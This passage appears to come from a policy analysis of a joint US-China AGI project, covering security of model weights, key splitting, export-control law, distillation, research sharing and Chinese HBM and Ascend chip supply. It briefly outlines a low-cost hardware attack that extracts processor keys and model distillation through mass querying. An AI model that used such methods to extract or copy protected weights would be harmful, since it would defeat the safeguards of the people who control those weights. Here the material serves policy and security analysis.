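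Confidential computing protects model weights well against a curious system administrator or a thief who steals a disk, but much less well against a government that controls the building. Chip companies designed it for cloud customers who do not trust the operator's software, and they do not promise that it will withstand a laboratory taking the hardware apart. In the H100 and H200, the weights are unencrypted in the memory beside the processor.

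Cheap equipment can defeat parts of the system. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's main processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with these keys can forge the signed statement in step 2, and the researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection. Manufacturers may fix this weakness in later chips, but the site would be using chips that are already a few years old.

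Inspectors would make the attack harder, because someone would have to open a server and install the device without being noticed. But they could not help if Beijing expelled them. If the site's staff then kept the power on, the weights would stay in the chips' memory while specialists tried to extract them. The specialists would have 2,500 servers to practise on and would need to succeed only once.

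Sealing a model also hinders research. Chinese scientists could query it, but they could not examine its internal workings or modify it freely, which may be what they joined the project to do.

Encryption would probably catch or delay quiet theft, but the project should not rely on it to survive a seizure. It should therefore send to Shanghai only models it could accept losing. BIS was at least as cautious in 2025. It required approved data centres to have guards, vetted staff and tamper-detection equipment, and it still did not let them keep controlled weights in a D:5 country.

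In the own-chips form, the American side would have even less reason to trust a seal. The secret keys would be in chips that a Chinese company designed, and that company, or a government with power over it, might have kept copies of them. Beijing could suspect Nvidia of the same thing.

### Splitting the key among governments

Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and splitting them among the nine founding members, if this proves technically feasible. Six members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt and run the model. This would guard against the United States taking full control once the project had built AGI.

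Shamir's secret sharing is a standard way to divide a key like this. Take a small case with three members, any two of whom can unlock the model, and let the key be the number 7. The project picks a random straight line that has the value 7 at zero, for example

y = 7 + 3x

and gives each member one point on it. The first member gets the value at x = 1, which is 10, the second gets 13, and the third gets 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off 7. One member alone has a single point, and a line can pass through that point from any starting value, so the member learns nothing useful. For six out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with enormous numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that even five members together would know nothing about the key.

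Forethought's plan leaves China out of the split, but the two governments could adapt it for a more equal project by dividing the key in two and requiring both halves to decrypt the weights. The encrypted weights could stay in Singapore while Beijing kept its half of the key in China. Running the model would then require both governments' consent, so either could block it.

A split key is most effective before anyone uses the model. Once the members have unlocked it, the weights are in the memory of working chips, and whoever controls the building can try to keep them there. Forethought's kill switches are a safeguard for that stage. The project could also have the chips require a new key every few hours, so that a member could stop the model by not replying. But requiring the members to agree more often would make it easier for one of them to shut down a service that the other depends on.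 At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" on American AI. A split key would give China that power over the joint model too, while the United States kept its own.

Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and nobody has given a third party the means to decrypt it. That would let Forethought's founders keep encrypted parts in Tokyo or London without creating an export. But the exemption does not apply if somebody intentionally stores the data in Russia or in a D:5 country, such as China. It therefore covers encrypted data that passes through China on the internet, but not an encrypted file stored on a disk in Shanghai.

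This makes little difference today, because BIS does not generally require a licence for weights even when sending them is an export. If BIS required one by letter or restored the control, the sealed copy near Shanghai would need a licence, and so might any encrypted part of the weights that Beijing held. The arrangement with the file in Singapore would be less likely to need one, since China would have only half a key and nothing to decrypt with it. A cautious project would still ask BIS first, because the EAR can treat handing over a decryption key like handing over the data it decrypts.

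### Copying a model through its outputs

Even if a model's weights stay out of China, developers there can copy some of its abilities through *distillation*. They send the model a large number of questions, collect the answers and train a weaker model to give similar ones. The weaker model can pick up much of the stronger model's skill at the tasks in the questions.

A model can improve a lot by training on relatively few answers from a stronger model. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. If each answer were 5,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), 800,000 answers would total 4 billion tokens. A Chinese developer paying $25 per million tokens could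 get that many answers from an American model for $100,000.

The main objection to the access-only form is that China could use its access to the project's model to improve its own, and end up with weights that nobody outside China could monitor or switch off. The project could limit how many questions each institution asks, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and look for suspicious patterns. These measures make this harder, but a useful service has to answer questions, and a patient developer can spread its questions over many accounts.

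Official access might make some of this easier to police. Chinese users now have to disguise their location to use American models. The project would give named institutions accounts and could compare each institution's queries with its stated work. Other Chinese developers could still use false accounts, as they can now.

Distillation also needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. The weaker model learns what to do in the cases the answers cover, but it may do badly in others. This leak matters less for the other forms of the project, because Chinese researchers who help build a model would learn more from that work than from the model's answers.

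### How far behind the Chinese models are

Supporters of access can reply that China has little left to copy. Chinese companies already release strong models whose weights anyone can download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. In July it found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 roughly equal to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review. That month Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5.

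If Chinese models are about six months behind, access to the project's model would show Chinese developers roughly the last six months of progress. Malicious users also have less need for the project's model, since they can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards.

But even a six-month gap can matter if the newest models are the first that can do something dangerous, as officials feared with Mythos 5 and hacking. A coding leaderboard also measures only part of what a model can do. And the gap may be short partly because Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models, as the US government alleges. If so, the strength of Chinese models is evidence that copying works, and a project that made copying easier would help keep the gap short.

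Hoefer distinguishes two ways a government could decide which models to restrict. Officials could ask what a model adds to the capabilities already available, in which case Chinese open models weaken the case for restricting American models other than the newest. Or they could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if a Chinese model already has it. Hoefer thinks agencies may drift towards the second approach because it is easier to administer, since they would not have to track what every other model can do.

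The project could try to satisfy both sides by giving China each model about six months after its first use elsewhere. By then Chinese developers would probably have something similar, so they would gain little by copying it. But Beijing would also gain little from the access, and might not think it worth joining a project to get it.

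## Technical data and know-how

Researchers on a joint project would have to share training methods, which the EAR mostly do not control, and some knowledge of how to keep a large cluster working, which the EAR control in part. They would not need to share the technology for designing and making chips, which the EAR control tightly. Because the leading labs protect their training methods mainly through secrecy, the project would depend more on companies like OpenAI agreeing to disclose them than on BIS granting licenses.

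### What is on the control list

Technical data here means three different bodies of knowledge:

- *Training methods* are the algorithms, code and data recipes for making a model, along with ways of testing it.
- *Cluster operations* covers how to connect, run and repair many thousands of chips.
- *Chip technology* covers how to design chips and manufacture them.

The EAR control technology according to what it is for. To find out whether a document needs a licence, an exporter therefore checks which item the document helps to make or use, and whether the Commerce Control List has an entry for technology for that purpose.

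Entry 3E001 on the US export control list covers the know-how for developing or producing advanced AI chips. Section 742.6, *Regional stability*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), requires a licence to send this know-how to China. The same section covers technology for high-bandwidth memory and many chipmaking machines. It also covers some technology that Chinese companies create themselves. For example, a Shanghai company that designs an AI chip with American software may need a US licence to send the design to a foreign factory, unless the factory is in one of certain partner countries.

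The control list partly covers know-how for operating clusters. Entry 4E001 has long covered technology for the "development", "production" or "use" of listed computers (Federal Register, 2006), which now include servers with advanced AI chips. But the EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS has long read the definition as requiring all six. A guide to replacing a failed server would therefore not meet it, though a complete service package, from installation to refurbishing, probably would.

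The Commerce Control List has no general entry for training methods, such as data recipes, and since November 2026 it has had none for the AI models they help to make. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) says that even the 2025 control on weights did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or the code around it. Unpublished American training code is therefore normally EAR99, and a developer can send it to most Chinese recipients without a licence, though not to an organisation on the Entity List, such as Zhipu.

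BIS could change this quickly. In January 2020 it used its temporary 0Y521 category to control software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. It could list a training method in the same way if the Defense and State Departments agreed. Under section 742.6 such a listing lapses after a year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the US government has proposed the control to its international partners. Any further extension requires a special decision. BIS could also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The June letter to Anthropic required a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The passage quoted in the article does not mention training methods.

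For now, companies protect these methods with access limits, employment contracts and trade-secret law. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and cluster software in Google's AI data centres. They alleged that he pasted text from internal files into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Trade-secret law would not have prevented Google from choosing to give its cluster software to a Chinese partner.

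The licence requirements for advanced-chip technology in Section 742.6, as it stood in June 2026, do not apply to "deemed exports", such as telling a Chinese employee in California about controlled technology. Know-how about gate-all-around transistors, the type in the newest chips, has a separate entry, 3E905, and Chinese nationals generally do not get a similar exemption for it.

### Published information and fundamental research

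The EAR does not cover published information, so an American researcher can send a colleague in Beijing any paper from a public website, or the training software that Meta and Nvidia release openly. If authors intend to publish a manuscript, the exclusion in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also lets them send it to foreign co-authors, journal editors or the organisers of an open conference.

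A second exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, even if they are not yet in a manuscript. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, section 734.8 of the EAR, defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, they must intend to publish, but a journal does not have to accept the work.

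The exclusion does not cover controlled technology used in the research. If Nvidia lent confidential chip drawings to a university team, the drawings would remain subject to the EAR even if the team published everything it found. A result also becomes subject to the EAR once the researchers or their employer decide to keep it private.

Most work on a joint AGI project would not qualify as fundamental research under Section 734.8, because the project would probably have secrecy rules like MAGIC's. The section allows a sponsor to check that a paper does not jeopardize a patent or reveal the sponsor's own secrets, and it allows researchers to volunteer for review by the US government. It does not allow for review by a joint US-Chinese board that can stop publication because a method is dangerous.

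An unpublished training method that is subject to the EAR has no entry on the Commerce Control List, so whether research qualifies as fundamental matters mainly when a partner is on the Entity List. BIS advises that collaboration limited to fundamental research cannot fall under the Entity List's licence requirements. An American team could study how to detect deception in language models with Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, provided that both meant to publish the results. The team would need a licence to give Zhipu unpublished code for the project's main model.

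Publication would also protect shared work if the US government later tried to restrict it, because BIS's letters apply only to items subject to the EAR, and published information generally is not. The project could therefore publish its safety tests, but it could hardly publish its best training methods, because every other lab would then have them.

### What each form would have to share

The access-only form needs none of this knowledge to reach China. Users need instructions for the service, and those would normally be public.

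In the outside-China form, Chinese researchers cannot improve a model without knowing how the project trains it, so they need the training methods for at least the part they work on. They also need to know something about running the cluster, because hardware failures often interrupt training. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and traced most of them to hardware. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 146,000 chips would have about 69 a day, or one every 21 minutes. Researchers have to know how often to save their work, how to restart a run, and how to tell a faulty chip from a mistake in their code. They do not have to know how to repair a faulty chip, because the data centre's technicians can do that.

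If the cluster is abroad and its Chinese users exceed the threshold in section 744.24, some operating know-how needs a licence along with the hardware. A supplier sending a full service package to a cluster in Japan should include the package in its licence application for the chips.

The inside-China form needs more, because technicians near Shanghai have to install and maintain 2,500 servers. The EAR have a licence exception for the minimum information a customer needs to install, run, check and repair equipment exported under a licence. But section 744.24 rules out licence exceptions above a threshold that the site would far exceed, so the chip licence ought to name the manuals and the technicians' training. Local staff could replace broken servers whole and send them to Nvidia for repair. This would keep the more detailed repair knowledge out of China and help the inspectors account for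 every chip.

If China used its own chips, much of the knowledge of how to run them would pass from Chinese engineers, who know their machines best, to Americans. The engineers might need Beijing's permission to share it, because China restricts exports of some of its technology. American researchers would also have to adapt the project's training code to the Chinese chips. They could do so with the programming manuals, without teaching anyone to design a better chip. Such teaching could trigger the US rules on Americans' help to Chinese chipmaking.

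None of the four forms needs chip technology to reach China, since the chips either arrive finished or are already there. Researchers have to understand a chip in detail to get the most from it, but DeepSeek made substantial progress without access to Nvidia's designs. It programmed parts of its V3 model's training in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips that Nvidia documents publicly. BIS could therefore leave the control on chip technology fully in place for every form.

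### One research team over a month

Suppose three American and three Chinese researchers, all employed by the project, work together at the cluster in Japan. Their job is to find a mix of training data that makes the next model better at mathematics without making it worse at anything else. They have 500 H200s, fewer than the 757 that Chinese companies could use without a licence.

They first compare 40 mixes on small models, each with 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one small model needs

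6 × 3 billion × 60 billion = 1.1 × 10^21 operations

At 40% of peak speed, the 500 chips train each model in an hour and a half and all 40 in two and a half days. The team then trains two models with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text, one with the old mix and one with the best new mix. Each needs a hundred times as many operations and takes a little over six days. At Meta's failure rate, the team should expect about three interruptions.

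| Days | Work | What the team has to share | What the project can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Agree on a starting point | Architecture and training code of the small model; the current data mix; the mathematics tests | Weights and full training code of the main model; other teams' plans |
| 6–10 | Train 40 small models | Settings and results of every run, including the failures | Raw data files, which the code can read without anyone copying them |
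| 11–24 | Train two larger models | Training curves, error logs, restart procedures | Repair manuals, plans of the cluster's network |
| 25–30 | Write up the result | The new mix and the reasons for it | How the main run will use the mix, and how well it works at full size |

Nothing the team has to share is on the control list. The repair manuals might be, but the team can work without them.

Withholding some information would hurt the research. If the three Chinese researchers never learn how their mix performed in the main model, they can't tell which of their small-scale results to trust, and they will probably choose worse experiments the following month. Their American colleagues would have the same problem unless the project told only them, which would soon create two classes of team member.

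### Know-how cannot be recalled

If the project broke up after that month, the Chinese researchers would still know the data mix and which of the other 39 did worse. Anyone who repeated the work with that knowledge would not have to pay for those runs again.

It is also very hard to keep such knowledge from leaking. A 2,000-word description of a training method takes up about 12,000 bytes. The speed cap calculated for the one-terabyte model, which is meant to stretch the copying of its weights to six months, would let that description through in a fifth of a second. A researcher could also memorise it.

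A training method can be worth more to China than a shipment of chips. Suppose Chinese developers train models on 500,000 chips, roughly the upper limit that Tang and Tran's figures imply for one year of Chinese production. A method that did the same work with 10% less computing would free 50,000 chips, compared with the 20,000 that the site near Shanghai would have. Inspectors could count the chips at the site, but they would have no way to track everywhere Chinese companies used the method. Revoking a licence would stop further teaching, but companies could keep using what they had already learned.

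The loss from sharing know-how shrinks with time. Training methods go out of date, rival labs rediscover them, and Chinese labs publish many of their own. If Chinese models are about six months behind, most of what a Chinese researcher takes home would perhaps have reached China within a year anyway. The Americans would also learn from their Chinese colleagues. But a researcher who has spent two years at the frontier also takes home a sense of which ideas are worth trying, which probably stays useful longer than any single method.

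### Keeping Chinese teams to testing and safety

The project could try to limit this loss by having American teams develop the training methods while Chinese teams handle testing and safety. Some testing and safety work needs very little inside knowledge. For example, testers can check whether a model gives dangerous advice by querying it on the project's servers and scoring the answers.

Other tests are hard to interpret without knowing how the project made the model. If the model scores 95% on a mathematics exam, the testers need to know whether the exam questions were in its training data. If it stops helping with cyberattacks after an update, they need to know whether it has learned to refuse such requests in general or only the ones in the test. The American teams could tell them, but the Chinese testers would have to take their word for it. A search tool could solve the first problem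 by letting testers look for exam questions in the training data without seeing the full training recipe. Solving the second probably requires seeing the training code.

Safety research is even harder to separate from training. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on safety, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn its language models into ChatGPT. A Chinese team trying to make models follow instructions reliably would be working on one of the main things that make them useful.

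Testing also exposes the testers to a model's most dangerous abilities. For example, a team that checks whether the model can write attack code will end up with any attack code it writes. The two countries could run the weapons-related tests separately and exchange only their conclusions, but that would take some of the most important work away from the Chinese teams.

With this division of labour, China would help to judge the model but not learn how to build one. That might be worth having, and it would go further than the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected the two governments to discuss, but "joint oversight of an American project" would be a more accurate name for it. Forethought's plan could work this way, since it gives Chinese researchers no stated role. OpenSeek could not, because Goldstein and Salib want both countries to have the best model at all times. Chinese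 testers who never saw the training methods could not tell whether the American side was using those methods to build a better model elsewhere.

The project could instead divide the research by model size. Mixed teams would develop training methods on models below some limit, perhaps the 10^24 operations at which MAGIC would stop other developers, and a smaller, more strictly vetted group would run the full-scale training. The larger models in the data-mix example would use about a tenth of that limit. Chinese researchers would then really help to build the model. But the limit would protect less than it appears to, because labs experiment on small models to find methods that also work on large ones.

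## High-bandwidth memory and Chinese-designed chips

A joint project would need the United States to relax its export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only if China had to contribute more of its own chips than Chinese memory makers could supply with HBM. They could probably supply enough for a Chinese site with 20,000 of these chips. But even a small site might need permission from BIS, which has warned that merely using Huawei's Ascend AI chips may break US export rules.

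### Why an AI chip waits for its memory

A processor can only work on numbers that have reached it. Suppose a single H100 runs a language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. To write one token of an answer, the chip has to read all the weights from memory and do about two operations with each parameter:

- Reading the weights takes 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 21 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic takes 140 billion operations ÷ 1,980 trillion a second = 0.07 milliseconds.

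The processor therefore sits idle more than 99% of the time. An H200 has faster memory and reads the weights in under 15 milliseconds, so it generates about 40% more tokens a second.

Operators reduce the waste by answering many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for the whole group. With about 300 users, the reading and the arithmetic would take equally long. But the chip must also store separate data for each conversation, and this H100 has only about 10 gigabytes free, so it may run out of memory before it reaches 300 users.

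Training and *prefill*, the stage in which a model processes a long prompt before answering, depend less on fast memory. Both handle many tokens together, so the chip does more arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory.

### How HBM is built and who makes it

HBM consists of ordinary computer memory chips (DRAM) stacked on top of each other, with vertical wires running through the silicon. A stack of HBM3E, the type in the H200, has 8 or 12 layers and 1,024 data connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. At the top speed of 9.6 billion bits a second per connection, the stack delivers

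1,024 × 9.6 billion ÷ 8 = about 1,229 billion bytes a second

or 1,229 GB/s. The stacks sit beside the processor on an *interposer*, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many connections.

Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM. SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

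### What entry 3A090.c controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added HBM to the control list in December 2024 as ECCN 3A090.c. The entry covers any stack with a *memory bandwidth density* (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. If an HBM3E stack measures about 110 square millimetres, its density at top speed is about 11 GB/s per square millimetre, more than five times the threshold. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It chose density over total bandwidth because chip designers could otherwise have easily avoided the control by using more, smaller stacks.

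Under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, SK Hynix and Samsung need a US licence to ship HBM from South Korea to China, or to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere else. BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications for Chinese companies, but a presumption of approval if the recipient in China is, for example, an American company's packaging plant.

A licence exception lets American and allied companies send some older HBM to packaging plants in China. The memory's bandwidth must be below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, or 363 GB/s for a 110-square-millimetre stack. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the plant. Unless the plant belongs to an American or allied company, it must return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the stacks in them. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than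 1% and the seller cannot explain why, it must report the difference to BIS.

This exception would not help China build chips for a joint project. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, gets about 1,000 GB/s from each of its four memory stacks. Its TPP of about 8,000 is also well above the limit for advanced AI chips, and the exception generally does not cover memory for chips that powerful.

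### Memory already mounted on a chip

Entry 3A090.c covers loose high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Once a manufacturer has mounted HBM beside a processor in a package that mainly processes data, BIS classifies the package as a chip under the other paragraphs of 3A090. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM, so exporting 20,000 H200s would bring 120,000 stacks into China under the chip licence alone. BIS could therefore approve the data centre near Shanghai without relaxing the control on loose HBM.

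A thief would have little reason to strip the memory from those chips. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a deliberately low price of $15 a gigabyte for smuggled HBM, which makes the 141 gigabytes in an H200 worth about $2,100. Even at five times that price, the memory would be worth far less than the whole chip, which sells for more than $110,000 in mainland China as part of a server.

Since the access-only and outside-China forms put no chips in China, only the own-chips form could need loose memory there.

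### How memory limits Huawei's output

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and relies mainly on SMIC, the largest Chinese chip factory operator, to make the processors. Memory seems to be scarcer than the capacity to make these processors. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of the 45,000 advanced wafers SMIC could process each month by the end of that year.

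Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table shows where their memory comes from. The last column gives the chips' combined arithmetic speed in H100 equivalents, calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Equivalent H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
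| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The total is less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. It is higher than Tang and Tran's figures, which imply fewer than 500,000 Chinese chips comparable to the H200. The difference may be mainly due to the 950PR, which has much slower memory than an H200. Without it, Epoch AI's total is about 500,000 H100s.

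The stockpile shows how a supply of stacks turns into a number of chips. Chinese companies had collected about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the control took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and that 80% of chips survive packaging. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Huawei's share is 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks.
2. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, or 8 stacks. Since one package in five fails, each working chip uses up 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 stacks.
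3. The older 910B has half as much memory, so each working chip uses up 5 stacks.
4. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs from the stockpile, which took 6.1 million + 1.5 million = 7.6 million stacks.
5. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stockpile that year. Its smuggling figures are speculative, since it infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle.

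### How far Chinese memory makers have come

The leading Chinese maker is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest producer of ordinary DRAM. It has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers, and Reuters reported in October that it planned to begin limited production within two months. About 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. People familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*.

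Chipmakers will keep producing despite low yields if buyers are desperate enough. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20–50% more than two months earlier.

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026. Those chips would need 1.2 million usable stacks, at five for each working chip. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI also assumes some output from a smaller company, XMC, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production there. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it, so outsiders cannot easily check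 the estimate.

CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai that it hopes to finish by the end of 2026. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Huawei could make chips equivalent to about a million H100s a year with Chinese HBM alone, roughly eight times as many as in 2026. That would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's output.

### What China could contribute now

If China equipped the site near Shanghai with 20,000 Ascend 950DTs instead of H200s, it would need 80,000 HBM stacks, or 100,000 if one package in five failed. If a quarter of CXMT's stacks were usable, the company would have to build 400,000 to get 100,000 usable ones. This would take about 8% of the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to receive in 2026, or 17% if the true supply is half as large. At Huawei's September price, the chips would cost about 5 billion yuan, or $740 million. A government could equip the site this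 way without any American memory.

The site would be weaker than one with H200s, though how much weaker depends on the task. A 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H200 but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so it would do relatively well at running finished models, where the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. That would suit OpenSeek's roughly equal split of inference compute.

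Training would be harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and more memory would not fix that.

China could also contribute the 950PR, which Huawei makes in larger numbers because the chip does not need scarce HBM. Epoch AI concludes from the chip's layout that its memory is closer to the kind in phones and laptops. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, but on paper it could also do some training work. Its arithmetic is slow as well as its memory, so it has almost as much memory bandwidth per operation as an H100.

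### If China's share had to grow

Relaxing the memory controls becomes relevant if the agreement requires China to supply a whole frontier cluster from its own chips. The example training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days needed 146,000 H100s. If a 950DT does half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones, as Nvidia's chips do, it performs about 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the run would need about 290,000 950DTs, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026.

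Other buyers want the same chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TrendForce. If those came out of the 240,000 with Chinese HBM, the project would be left with 80,000, which is 210,000 fewer than it needs. To fill the gap with imported memory, Huawei would need 1.05 million stacks, at five per chip.

BIS could license that quantity for one packaging plant and one project without changing the rule for anyone else. The licence would also have to address the Entity List restrictions on Huawei and SMIC. But it would be much harder to monitor than a licence for finished chips. With a 20% failure rate, the plant would report about 52,500 failed packages containing 210,000 stacks. If some of those packages actually worked, Huawei could sell them elsewhere, so inspectors would have to test the rejects as well as count the chips that reached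 the site.

Imported memory would benefit buyers outside the project even if inspection were perfect, because every imported stack in a project chip frees a Chinese stack for another buyer. If Huawei would otherwise have given the project priority, the imports would just let it make more chips for its other customers.

HBM is also in short supply worldwide. Of the 1.05 million stacks, 840,000 would end up in working Ascend chips. Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks, so those 840,000 stacks would equip 105,000 B200s, more than the 64,000 needed for the entire training run. A project whose only goal was to finish the run would do better to put the memory into Nvidia chips at a site outside China.

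The project could also wait until Huawei can make enough chips with Chinese HBM. If Huawei reaches Epoch AI's projection for 2028, a cluster equal to 146,000 H100s would take about 15% of the chips it makes with Chinese HBM that year. The HBM controls therefore need to be relaxed only if the agreement requires a large Chinese cluster, built from Chinese chips, within the next year or so. Beijing might also want HBM relief for its own industry in exchange for joining, but the project itself wouldn't need it.

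### Whether Americans may use Ascend chips

In May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on Chinese AI chips. It said the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in breach of US export rules. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated those rules, but soon softened this to a warning about the risk of using them.

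The warning rests on General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids anyone to buy, use, service or finance an item subject to the regulations if they know someone broke the rules in supplying it. BIS reasoned that the foreign direct product rules are likely to cover advanced Chinese chips, even ones that never leave China. If the factory or designer needed a licence and did not get one, anyone who knowingly uses the chips may be breaking the law.

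BIS has a strong case on the 910C. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of processor wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, Sophgo, in violation of US controls. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC processors and Korean memory. The 950 series probably relies much more on SMIC and Chinese memory, but SMIC uses American machines.

It is unclear whether BIS still applies the guidance in December 2026. Legal 500 does not mention it among the changes in the November 2026 rule, which suggests that the rule did not change it. BIS could have withdrawn it separately, since it can withdraw guidance without a formal rule. The legal risk would remain even then, because General Prohibition 10 is part of the regulations.

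In the own-chips form, an American researcher who sent a training job to an Ascend cluster might therefore need permission, even though no American hardware had entered China. Chinese staff could run the job for her, but she would still knowingly be relying on the chips. The requirement matters more to OpenAI or Anthropic, which could face penalties at home, than to a Chinese company that already uses Ascend chips.

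BIS could solve the problem with a narrow authorisation that lets named participants use a listed set of Ascend chips at one site, and states that this does not excuse how Huawei obtained them. This would not involve exporting anything to China. A project with Chinese chips would need the authorisation, or at least a written assurance, before any American logged in.

### Making Chinese designs abroad

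China could also try to contribute more by having a foreign factory make its chips. TSMC's most advanced processes fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's. A better processor would also get more computing out of each scarce stack of memory.

A joint project would have to relax two sets of foundry rules. The first dates from January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories and for the companies that package and test chips. A factory must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, this presumption covers processors from the 16/14-nanometre generation, which is several generations older than the H100's.

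JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption. An approved or authorised designer can attest that the chip is below the performance limits. The factory can package the chip outside China and the other embargoed countries and check its transistor count, or an approved packaging company can do the check. All three are for weaker chips, so an honest declaration about a 950DT would not help Huawei.

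The November 2026 rule narrowed these routes for designers in China and some other countries, according to Legal 500. It also requires a licence worldwide when a factory or packaging company ships an advanced AI chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight notes that only designers from Taiwan and certain allied country groups can become authorised. This excludes Chinese companies, and even Israeli ones, so a Chinese designer would need approval from BIS itself, and its chips would still need a licence to enter China.

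If China contributes chips that SMIC can make, BIS can leave the foundry rules in place for the 20,000-chip site, because SMIC appears to have enough capacity for the processors.

Huawei could not get around the HBM control by sending SMIC's processors to a packaging company in South Korea, which would mount Korean memory on them and return finished chips. Although no loose HBM would enter China, the packaging company would need a licence to ship chips that Huawei had designed, and Samsung or SK Hynix would still need one to supply memory for a Chinese company, even if they delivered it outside China.

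## Chipmaking equipment

No form of a joint project would require the United States to relax its controls on chipmaking machines, whether Nvidia or Huawei designs the chips. The project needs finished chips, and Chinese factories already have enough machines to print the processors for a cluster of Chinese-designed chips. Machines ordered specially for the project would also take well over a year to produce their first chips.

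### Printing circuits with light

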